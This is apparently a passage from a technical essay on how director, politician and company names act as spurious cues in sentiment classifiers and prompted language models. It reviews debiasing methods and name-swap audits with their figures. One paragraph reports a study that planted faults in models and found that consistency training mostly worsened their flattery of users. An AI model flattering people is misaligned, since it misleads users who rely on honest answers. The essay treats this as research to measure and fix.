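Balancing the counts does not guarantee that a name gets a weight of zero. In one of the earlier examples, the other words alone gave the director's positive reviews a 0.95 probability of being positive and the negative ones 0.2, so the name needed no weight even though 16 of the 20 reviews were positive. If balancing leaves four of each, those probabilities add up to 4.6, but only 4 reviews are positive. With the other weights held fixed, training would lower the name's weight to −0.78, turning a harmless name into evidence against a film. It therefore makes sense to run a name-swap test first and balance only the names that affect predictions.

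### Letting a program write the missing reviews

Instead of dropping reviews, one can add edited copies that keep the director's name but reverse the sentiment. Human editors took about five minutes per review to do this. Wang and Culotta (2020) automated the editing in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*. Their method finds the opinion words, replaces them with their opposites, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so it needs no list of names.

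It starts with the words that have large weights in an ordinary logistic regression. It matches their contexts much as Wang and Culotta did in their study of the movie snippets, but the matched sentence must have the opposite label and also loses one of its own high-weight words. "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film" are a perfect match because both are left with "film". A word whose best match has a similarity above 0.95 counts as a likely cause of the label. On the movie reviews this produced only 32 words, 27 of which human annotators also considered causes.

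The program then looks up antonyms in an online dictionary and accepts one only if its weight has the opposite sign from the original word's. For "boring" it found "interesting", and for "fantastic" it found "unimpressive" and "inferior". Finally, it replaces every listed word in a training review with an antonym, reverses the label, and adds the result to the training data.

Wang and Culotta tested the classifiers on original reviews and on reviews that people had edited to express the opposite opinion. Each cell gives percent accuracy on the original reviews, then on the edited reviews.

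| Reviews added to the training data | Full IMDb reviews | Single IMDb sentences | Kindle sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 / 61.5 | 71.1 / 60.5 | 88.8 / 51.4 |
| Machine-written, words found by the program | 74.2 / 74.4 | 68.5 / 66.0 | 86.6 / 62.4 |
| Machine-written, words chosen by people | 77.3 / 85.7 | 68.5 / 72.6 | 75.2 / 72.0 |
| Human-written | 81.8 / 86.9 | 70.5 / 76.2 | not tested |

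The gains of 12 to 25 points reported in the paper's abstract required people to choose the words or write the reviews. The fully automatic version gained 5.5 to 13 points on the edited texts. Choosing the words takes much less work than editing 1,700 reviews, because the benefit levelled off after about 100 words.

Wang and Culotta attribute the lower accuracy on original reviews to the loss of spurious correlations that still held there. This seems unlikely for the full reviews, because the human-written reviews also weakened those correlations without lowering accuracy on the originals. Bad edits are a more likely cause. If "boring" is on the word list and "loved" is not, the automatic method changes "boring at first, but I loved every minute" to "interesting at first, but I loved every minute" and labels it negative. This can happen many times in a long review. With an LSTM instead of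 logistic regression, the automatic version of the full reviews lowered accuracy by 12 points on the originals and raised it by less than 4 on the edited ones.

Training on the added reviews moved the weights in the right direction. In the original data, critics tended to give high ratings to what they called "films" and low ratings to what they called "movies", so "movie" had a weight of −0.236. This was just enough to cancel the +0.231 for "good", and the classifier labelled "Really good movie" negative. After the training, the weight was 0.028 for "movie" and 0.714 for "good".

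In the Kindle data, "free" only moved from −1.41 to −0.919, probably because a review gets a counterpart only if it contains a listed word. A director's name would also keep part of its weight. If half of the invented director's reviews contain a listed word, the program adds 2 positive and 8 negative reviews to the original 16 positive and 4 negative ones. The name then has 18 positive mentions and 12 negative ones, and its naive Bayes weight falls from 1.39 to 0.41.

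Tuning the L2 penalty alone helped little. Wang and Culotta varied its strength by a factor of 10,000, and the best setting improved accuracy on edited texts by about two points at most.

### Training for the worst group

Group-based methods leave the text alone and change which errors count. They need a group for every training review, such as "mentions Spielberg and is negative". Worst-group optimisation, usually called GroupDRO, replaces the average loss over all reviews with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

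$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac1{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

Suppose the director's 16 positive reviews have a loss of 0.2 each and the 4 negative ones a loss of 1.2 each, for an average of 0.40. Changing the classifier so that the loss is 0.35 on each positive review and 0.7 on each negative one raises the average to 0.42. Ordinary training would not favor this change because it minimizes the average loss, but GroupDRO would, because it minimizes the worst group's loss, which falls from 1.2 to 0.7.

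Last-layer retraining (DFR) rests on the idea that an ordinarily trained network already recognises the opinion and merely gives it too little weight at the end. It freezes the network, takes a set $B$ with equal numbers from every group, and fits a new linear classifier to the network's output vectors $h(x)$:

$$\min_w\;\frac1{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\ell\big(w^\top h(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

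As Holstege and colleagues describe it, the balanced set comes from the validation data, so only those examples need group labels.

Ravuru and Srivastava built the groups in their IMDb test of DFR from opinion words, so the test is a poor guide to how DFR handles names. Two collections of comments labelled for toxicity or abuse are a better comparison, because their misleading features include words that name a group of people without expressing hostility. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) trained BERT on both collections in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*. The table also includes their method, interpolated learning, which needs no group labels.

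| Method | News comments, average | News comments, minority | Tweets, average | Tweets, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.2% | 63.5% | 81.3% | 35.6% |
| GroupDRO | 82.1% | 69.5% | 76.2% | 57.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 83.7% | 69.8% | 76.3% | 56.9% |
| Interpolated learning | 84.7% | 73.9% | 78.8% | 61.2% |

On the tweets, GroupDRO and last-layer retraining each gained more than 21 points on the minority examples and lost about 5 points on average. On the news comments, they each gained about 6 points on the minority examples and lost 3.1 and 1.5 points on average, respectively. As with deleting words, whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common the minority examples will be in use.

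Groups based on directors' names can be too small to estimate the worst-group loss reliably. Four negative reviews are too few, and a collection with hundreds of directors would have hundreds of such groups. A developer could pool them into two groups, one for reviews in which the director's name predicts the right label and one for reviews in which it predicts the wrong label. The pooled groups would give usable estimates, but pooling treats a name with 16 positive and 4 negative reviews the same as one with 11 and 9.

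### Erasing the name from the vectors

Erasure works on the network's internal vectors. It needs examples with and without the feature, but not the sentiment labels. One such method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to tell from a vector $h$ whether the feature was in the text. That classifier has a direction $u$, which the method scales to length 1 and removes:

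$$h' = h-(u^\top h)\,u .$$

It then trains a new classifier on what remains and removes that direction as well, until no linear classifier can find the feature.

Erasing a direction can also remove other information that lies along it. Chew and colleagues found "spielberg" among words of approval after fine-tuning, so a direction that detects the name in such a model may also detect praise. If the cosine similarity between the name direction and the praise direction is 0.6, removing the first shortens the second to 0.8 of its length. This is one reason to balance the data before fine-tuning and erase the name direction afterwards. Switching off attention heads carries a similar risk.

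### Why the same methods fail for "not"

Joshi and colleagues tested balancing and erasure on an irrelevant feature and on a necessary one. They used Spielberg's name to explain the difference between the two, but ran their experiments on sentence pairs. For the irrelevant feature, they added two exclamation marks to the end of a quarter of the second sentences. In 90 percent of these pairs, the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it. For the necessary feature, they used the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. Changing those words, for example by removing "not", usually changes the label.

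They first balanced the labels within each group, then trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on the other. The choice of training group made little difference for exclamation marks but a large difference for word overlap. A model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. The two groups require different knowledge. A model needs to know a synonym to get from "the whole week" to "the entire week", but it needs geography to get from "northern Canada" to "a cold place".

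A sentiment classifier trained only on reviews without "not" would have the same problem, since balanced labels cannot teach it what "not bad" means. This test is harsh, because in practice nobody leaves out one group entirely. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that balancing often helps with necessary features too, because rare combinations such as double negatives then make up more of the training data. But balancing cannot make the model equally accurate with and without those features.

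Erasure separated the two kinds of feature more sharply. Removing information about exclamation marks from the vectors hardly affected accuracy. Removing word overlap took about 300 rounds of INLP, and accuracy on the minority pairs dropped steeply as the feature disappeared. When negation was removed, accuracy held up for longer and then fell suddenly. A model without information about "not" cannot distinguish "good" from "not good". Ravuru and Srivastava found similar damage when they used LEACE on sentiment words.

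Joshi and colleagues also measured how easily a linear classifier could find each feature in the model's vectors after training on balanced data. Their measure, compression, is higher when the feature is easier to find. Dropping pairs to balance the data cut compression from 47.6 to 10.2 for the exclamation marks, but left word overlap at about 3.5 and negation at 2.6. Two methods that give less weight to examples a shortcut can solve left the exclamation marks at 42.9 and 48.5. Even at 10.2, the classifier detected the marks 97.7 percent of the time. Finding "Spielberg" in a model's vectors therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the name to predict.

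Testing the result is also easier for a name, because swapping names changes nothing else of importance. Testing a necessary feature means changing the words around it, and the outcome depends on how they are changed. For example, RoBERTa correctly classified 93.6 percent of high-overlap pairs without entailment from the original dataset, but 56.2 percent of those from a specially written test with unfamiliar grammar.

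The argument for balancing assumes that the feature is independent of everything else that affects the label. This is only roughly true of directors' names, since "Spielberg" appears alongside certain titles, actors and genres. Two exclamation marks are a simpler case because they have no connection with the rest of the text.

### Methods that do not need to know the shortcut

Nobody can list every name in advance, so several recent methods try to do without a list. Interpolated learning, the last row in the toxicity table, begins with a small, weak model. The examples that this model gets wrong count as minority examples, on the theory that a weak model relies on shortcuts. During the main training, each majority example $x_i$ gets a random minority partner $x_j$ with the same label, and the classifier sees a blend of their vectors:

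$$z_i=(1-\lambda)\,h(x_i)+\lambda\,h(x_j),\qquad \lambda\sim\text{Uniform}(0,\,0.5).$$

Blending a positive review of a Spielberg film with a positive review of a Seagal film weakens the evidence from the name and keeps the label correct.

On the news comments this gained 10.4 points for the minority and cost only half a point on average. The sentiment results are more modest. A model trained on SST-2 improved from 87.2 to 90.1 percent on sentiment data from other sources. On Amazon reviews, Korakakis and colleagues report accuracy at the tenth percentile of reviewers, which rose from 53.8 to 55.2 percent. The small model did find about 95 percent or more of the known minority examples, but this does not show how many of its other mistakes were merely difficult texts. Directors' names are rare, so most of the reviews it gets wrong will have nothing to do with them. (One robustness test is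 hard to credit. With 5 percent of the training labels wrong, ordinary training supposedly scored 44 percent on the news comments, which is worse than guessing between two labels.)

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) select 10 percent of the training data. They first train a model to concentrate on the examples it finds easiest, so that it learns mostly the shortcut. They then train a second model to learn what the first one missed. Each example gets two difficulty scores, its average loss under each model. They keep the examples on which the shortcut fails and use the second model's score to choose the rest.

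The method of scoring examples and keeping a tenth of them was tested only on images. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the kind of bird, it raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2 to 91.9 percent and lowered average accuracy from 98.0 to 92.8 percent. A random tenth of the data with balanced groups did slightly better, with worst-group accuracy of 92.7 percent and average accuracy of 93.7 percent. Balancing requires group labels, so the scoring is mainly useful when those are missing. In movie reviews, keeping a tenth of the data would leave about two mentions of a director who had 20. That limits how much the classifier can learn about the name, but it also removes most of the examples it could use to learn how reviewers express opinions.

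Whitening, which takes even less compute, rescales the network's output vectors so that every direction has the same variance, then fits the linear classifier as usual. Holstege and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points this way, and accuracy averaged equally over the groups also rose. On their text benchmark, which uses sentence pairs with negation as the spurious feature, the change was not statistically significant. They suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and that the task may need it.

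Their theory indicates when whitening should work. In their artificial data, a genuine and a spurious feature both contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the spurious one has a correlation of $\rho$ with the label. With a large sample and even more columns of pure noise, their formulas imply that the spurious feature's pull on the whitened classifier, relative to the genuine one's, is

$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}.$$

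If the spurious feature agrees with the label 90 percent of the time ($\rho=0.8$), this is 2 percent for $\sigma=0.1$ but 59 percent for $\sigma=1$. Whitening removes the advantage of a large variance but cannot make up for features that the network measures poorly. For classifiers on word counts it could backfire, because it would remove the ordinary penalty's protection against rare names.

Developers of large language models often use consistency training, which teaches a model to give matching answers to related inputs or across repeated attempts. It often uses the model's own answers as labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency training methods to models with planted faults. One fault came from restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" was associated with high ratings in the training data and low ratings in the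 test data.

Five of the methods generate new labels, for example by keeping the answer in which the model is most confident. They reduced the fault in about half of 173 runs, as would be expected by chance. This may be because a model that has learned to trust "ambiance" makes the same mistake in every answer it compares. The title's word "entrench" fits the results on flattery, which most of the methods made worse, better than it fits this shortcut, which they did not reliably remove or strengthen.

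The other two methods compare a prompt that contains a misleading cue with one that does not. One trains the model to give the same answer to both. It reduced the failure rate by an average of 13.2 points and improved 14 of 20 runs. The other matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts and raised the rate by 9.5 points. Neither result was significant, and a split as uneven as 14 to 6 happens by chance about one time in nine. The first method is still more promising for names, because a developer can build the pair by swapping the director's name and check that the opinion in the review stays the same.

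## Names in language models prompted for a sentiment

A general language model can classify a review without training on labelled reviews. The user pastes the review into a prompt and asks whether it is positive or negative. This involves no review collection with 16 positive and 4 negative mentions of a director, so a developer has no training reviews to mask or balance. But the model has already been trained on an enormous amount of other text about famous people.

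### How pretraining links names to praise and blame

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in web pages, books and news. If words such as "masterpiece" often follow a director's name, the model can lower its loss by giving them a higher probability after that name, much as a sentiment classifier can by giving the name a positive weight. When a user later asks for the sentiment of a review, the model also predicts the answer as a next token, based on the whole prompt, so associations with the name can influence the answer along with the opinion in the review.

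*You are grounded!* (2020) found such associations without labelled reviews, by having several language models complete sentences that began with a first name and "is a". "Hillary" ranked first for negative completions in two sizes of GPT-2, and "Donald" ranked first in a third. Both names were constantly in the news, but "Jerry" ranked first in the original GPT, so associations with famous people explain only part of the pattern.

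Pretraining can also give a director's name associations that have little to do with films. A classifier trained on reviews learns only how the name correlates with ratings, but a general language model may also have learned from reports of a lawsuit or scandal involving the director. The name could therefore push a prompted model towards "negative" even if the director's films are well reviewed.

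The experiment with planted actors does not test this mechanism. Eshuijs and colleagues prompted GPT-2 for the sentiment of each review, but they also fine-tuned it on reviews with the planted names.

### Politicians' names in the same sentences

The most direct evidence comes from a name-swap test with politicians. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) asked language models for the sentiment towards one person in a sentence, rather than that of the whole text. They took 450 sentences from European news, with 150 each labelled positive, neutral and negative. They put each of 1,319 politicians' names into every sentence, in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

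The seven models were GPT-4o-mini, Aya-Expanse-32B, Mistral-7B and two sizes each of Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Qwen (7B and 72B). Each combination of model and language required 593,550 prompts, for a total of nearly 25 million.

To measure how much the answers depended on the name, they used entropy, which is zero when every name gets the same label and rises as the labels become more mixed. If $q_{ik}$ is the share of names for which sentence $i$ gets label $k$, the inconsistency over $m$ sentences is

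$$\mathrm{IC}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(-\sum_k q_{ik}\log q_{ik}\Big).$$

With logarithms to base 2, a sentence that the model labels positive for 90 percent of the names and neutral for the rest contributes 0.47. A model that always answered "neutral" would get a perfect score of zero, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent. Left-wing and centrist politicians tended to get more positive labels, and right-wing and far-right politicians more negative ones. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in the other three languages.

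On a scale from −1 for negative to +1 for positive, some politicians' average scores were:

| Name | Average score |
|---|---|
| Adolf Hitler | −0.81 |
| Joseph Stalin | −0.34 |
| Marine Le Pen | −0.28 |
| Donald Trump | −0.23 |
| Jacinda Ardern | +0.12 |
| John F. Kennedy | +0.13 |

The sentences are balanced, so a name with no influence should score about zero. A politician would score −0.23 if 23 sentences in 100 moved one step down, from positive to neutral or from neutral to negative. The largest favourable shifts are much smaller than the largest unfavourable ones. If Hitler's score is a plain average, at least 81 percent of the sentences with his name were classified as negative, although only a third were negative to begin with.

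Hitler's name is a poor test of how ordinary fame affects a model, though, because praise for him in a modern news sentence is so odd that a reader might suspect irony. Elbouanani and colleagues removed sentences that would become false with a new name, but some of the remaining sentences depend on who the person is. In one, somebody recommends that "Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties", and Mussolini is the name to be replaced. The recommendation reflects differently on a democratic politician than on Mussolini, so a model that changes its label is not clearly wrong.

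The sentences were also difficult to classify. In a preliminary test with the chosen prompt and the original names, the four models had F1 scores of only 0.59 to 0.73 in English. Many movie reviews state their opinion more plainly, so a name would be less likely to change the label.

### Fictional names and larger models

To test whether the politicians' reputations caused the shifts, Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each name with a fictional one, generated by GPT-4, for a person of the same gender, birth year and country. Inconsistency fell, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. The fictional names' average scores ranged from −0.06 to +0.04, compared with −0.81 to +0.14 for the real ones. Most of the effect therefore came from what the models had learned about the politicians.

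Some inconsistency remained. Women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, and several Russian names, including three Vladimirs, were among the lowest. A replacement name can therefore introduce a smaller bias of its own.

Names affected the labels more in larger models. Qwen-72B and Llama 3-70B gave right-wing and far-right politicians more negative labels than their smaller versions did, and the larger models' predictions were more consistent across languages. In Arabic, Llama 3-8B showed no significant bias against far-right politicians, but Llama 3-70B did. A larger model can classify sentences more accurately and also store more information about the people named in them, so a more accurate model won't necessarily be less affected by names.

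A follow-up is much larger but measures something slightly different. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 open-weight models in three languages. They inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into sentences that GPT-5.1 had written so that the text alone determined the label. Sentiment was one of several tasks. For each sentence, they compared a name's score $s$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all the names:

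$$\delta=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

They then averaged $\delta$ over the sentences. Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the size of the effect, so a name that changes the predicted probability by only a thousandth can still have a large $\delta$ if other names change it by similar amounts. The average mainly measures consistency, because it is far from zero when a name shifts the prediction in the same direction across sentences. Trump's −0.87 and Google's +0.82 do not measure how many labels changed.

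On this measure, the average bias was 0.105 for larger models and 0.076 for smaller ones. In a separate comparison, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced the average from 0.432 to 0.346. The difference by size supports the earlier finding that name effects become more regular in larger models, but it is not evidence that names change more of those models' answers.

### Company names in earnings reports

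An earlier study of company names found less regular effects. Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, used passages about business results from Japanese companies' earnings reports. They asked seven models to rate each passage from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once without the company's name in the prompt and once with it. The bias is the difference between the two ratings:

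$$\beta=s_{\text{with name}}-s_{\text{without name}}.$$

If a passage gets a 3 without the name and a 4 with it, the bias is +1. The percentages below follow from the counts that Nakagawa and colleagues report:

| Model | Valid pairs | Name raised the rating | Name lowered the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10,249 | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10,241 | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10,240 | 7.5% | 8.8% |
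| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10,249 | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9,950 | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10,192 | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1,876 | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Nearly all the changes were one point. Nakagawa and colleagues report that roughly 10 to 20 percent of ratings changed, but the share was 33 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo and 3 percent for Qwen2-7B, which often failed to give a valid rating. They conclude that better models are less biased. This holds for GPT-4o compared with GPT-3.5-turbo and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared with Claude 3 Haiku, but Gemini 1.5 Flash changed fewer ratings than the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

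Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the company. A model may give slightly different ratings when it answers the same prompt twice. Adding any name also makes the prompt more specific, so a fictional company name would be a better baseline than no name. GPT-4o tended to favour companies whose share prices had recently risen, while GPT-3.5-turbo tended to favour those whose prices had done worse. If both models had simply absorbed the same reputations, their biases should have been more alike.

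### Names in the prompt's own examples

Users often put a few labelled examples in the prompt, and these can create a spurious correlation. In a prompt with nine examples, a director named only once appears with only one label. The examples don't change the model's weights, but attention heads can copy information from them when the model produces its answer.

The main politician study has this weakness. The nine examples in its prompt include Angela Merkel three times, once as positive and twice as negative, and Marine Le Pen once, as negative. Part of Le Pen's score of −0.28 could therefore come from the prompt. The prompt probably doesn't explain the whole score, because she was also among the lowest-scoring politicians in the 2026 audit, which used different sentences and some prompts without examples.

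In that audit, prompts with examples had an average bias of 0.092, compared with 0.074 for prompts without them. The difference is small, and the names in the examples may not have caused it. A direct test would be to label an example about a Spielberg film positive in one prompt and negative in another, then compare the answers for a new review that mentions him. The opinion in the example would have to change with the label, so the test would also need a second pair of prompts with another director's name to separate the effect of "Spielberg" from that of the changed opinion.

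Leaving out the examples can also lower a model's performance. In the preliminary test in English, Llama 3-8B had an F1 score of 0.38 without examples and 0.59 with nine. For Llama 3-70B, the examples made almost no difference (0.74 and 0.73). If a model needs examples, the user can replace the names in them with placeholders or give each name one positive and one negative example.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

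Language models can also learn shortcuts from the wording of their instructions. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies sentence patterns, defined as sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same pattern, and a model that relies on it may answer "France" to both.

Researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open language model, on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.92 when a fact appeared in its usual pattern and 0.51 when it appeared in the pattern of another kind of fact. It still scored 0.90 when key words were replaced with their opposites but the usual pattern was kept. The 13-billion-parameter version had the same problem.

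Shaib and colleagues then looked for the effect in models they had not trained themselves. One task was to classify tweets from the Sentiment140 dataset. They used instructions from a public training collection and replaced some of the words with synonyms. The scores compare instructions that the researchers counted as familiar for a tweet with instructions they counted as foreign to it:

| Model | Familiar instructions | Foreign instructions |
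|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 |

These drops are weaker evidence than the experiment with planted patterns. An instruction counted as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as foreign otherwise. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close paraphrase too, so some drop would appear even without a shortcut. The scores for GPT-4o-mini are all close to multiples of one eighth or one ninth, which suggests very few test items. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on these instructions. They also tested no reasoning models.

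The finding still matters for name-swap tests. If a model's accuracy depends on how the question is worded, a name may change the answer under one wording but not another, so a test should use several wordings.

### Models of 2026

No published test appears to have swapped directors' or actors' names in movie reviews and given the reviews to a model that was only prompted for the sentiment. There also seems to be no name-swap test of sentiment on the commercial models released in 2026. The results of the politician and company studies can't be assumed to apply to these models, because those studies tested older models and their findings on model size and quality disagree.

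The closest test on recent models mostly used factual questions. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave short texts to Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in October 2026. The texts described ordinary people who shared a name with one of 995 public figures, 382 of them from film and television. The models had to give the person's occupation, age group, country and gender using only the text, or answer that they could not tell. The same texts with invented names served as a comparison.

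When the text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, none of the models gave the celebrity's details. When the text didn't mention an occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini correctly declined to give one. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation in 17.0 percent of cases, and never did so for the invented names. For example, it labelled the occupation as entertainment for "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". The figure was 13.9 percent for film and television names. Offering a bonus for specific answers raised the overall figure to 29.3 percent.

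A rating task in the same study is closer to sentiment. The models scored job applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, based only on a note about their hobbies. A celebrity's name raised Gemini's average by 0.28 points from a baseline of 1.08, although Gemini had never filled in a missing occupation, age or country from memory. A name can therefore affect a model's judgement even if the model passes a test on facts. GPT-5.6 Luna's average rose by 0.22, but this result was not statistically significant in the data Wang and Song had set aside for confirmation. Claude gave almost every applicant a 5.

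Masking the names, or adding a sentence saying that the person was not the celebrity, stopped GPT-5.6 Luna from filling in occupations, ages and countries. The added sentence would be false in a review of a Spielberg film, where the name refers to him. An instruction to judge only the opinion in the text would be the closest equivalent, but Wang and Song did not test it on reviews.

*CineSubBench* (2026) asked five models for narratives based on film subtitles, rather than for a sentiment. Changing the names of central characters lowered the narratives' scores, but the decrease was statistically clear only for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A new name can change gender cues and cultural associations as well as familiarity, so the result does not show that the models relied on memorized knowledge of the film.

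### When the name is useful context

In most of the politician sentences, the text alone determined the sentiment, so a label that changed with the name was an error. What counts as an error is less clear when the text is vague. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". They asked two GPT and two Llama models whether each statement was positive, neutral or negative about immigration, with no party named and with each of four parties named.

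Naming the Greens raised the chance of "positive" by 13.9 percentage points, and naming the far-right Freedom Party raised the chance of "negative" by 17.2. In an earlier experiment, ten human coders shifted in the same directions for these two parties but, unlike the models, did not shift for the two centrist parties.

A "modern" policy may mean different things to the Greens and the Freedom Party, so a reader can reasonably take the party into account. But if the party's name influences the label, a researcher comparing the parties' statements will find the parties further apart than their words are.

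Names can also help with forecasting. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) replaced company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah" to stop a model from using what it had learned about later events. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, argue that masking also removes useful context. Their example is an announcement of 10,000 layoffs, which looks like trouble at a failing retailer but may be good news at a profitable technology company.

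Sentiment scores from the original transcripts of companies' calls with investors predicted stock returns better than scores from anonymised versions. A related test on credit ratings used only calls that took place after the model's training data ended. The original text again did better, so memory of later events is an unlikely explanation. Names were only part of what the masking removed. Keeping either the numbers or the names of companies and people recovered more of the lost signal than keeping place names did. The test also measures how well the scores predict markets, so it doesn't show that names help a model read the opinion in a text.

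The strongest reason to leave names in movie reviews is that sarcasm and comparisons can depend on them. "As subtle as a Seagal film" sounds like praise to a reader who has never heard of Steven Seagal.

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) has some evidence from mock politeness, which is close to sarcasm. It uses 508 multiple-choice questions about characters in 170 scenes. When the researchers changed the characters' names but kept their ranks, relationships and dialogue, accuracy fell by 3.54 to 9.74 points on average for four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The original names therefore helped, but perhaps only because the models' training data included the scenes or discussions of them.

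A name-swap test for a prompted model should therefore score comparisons such as "as subtle as a Seagal film" separately. If swapping in another director's name changed the label, the inconsistency measure from the politician study would count the change as a fault, and a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every comparison.
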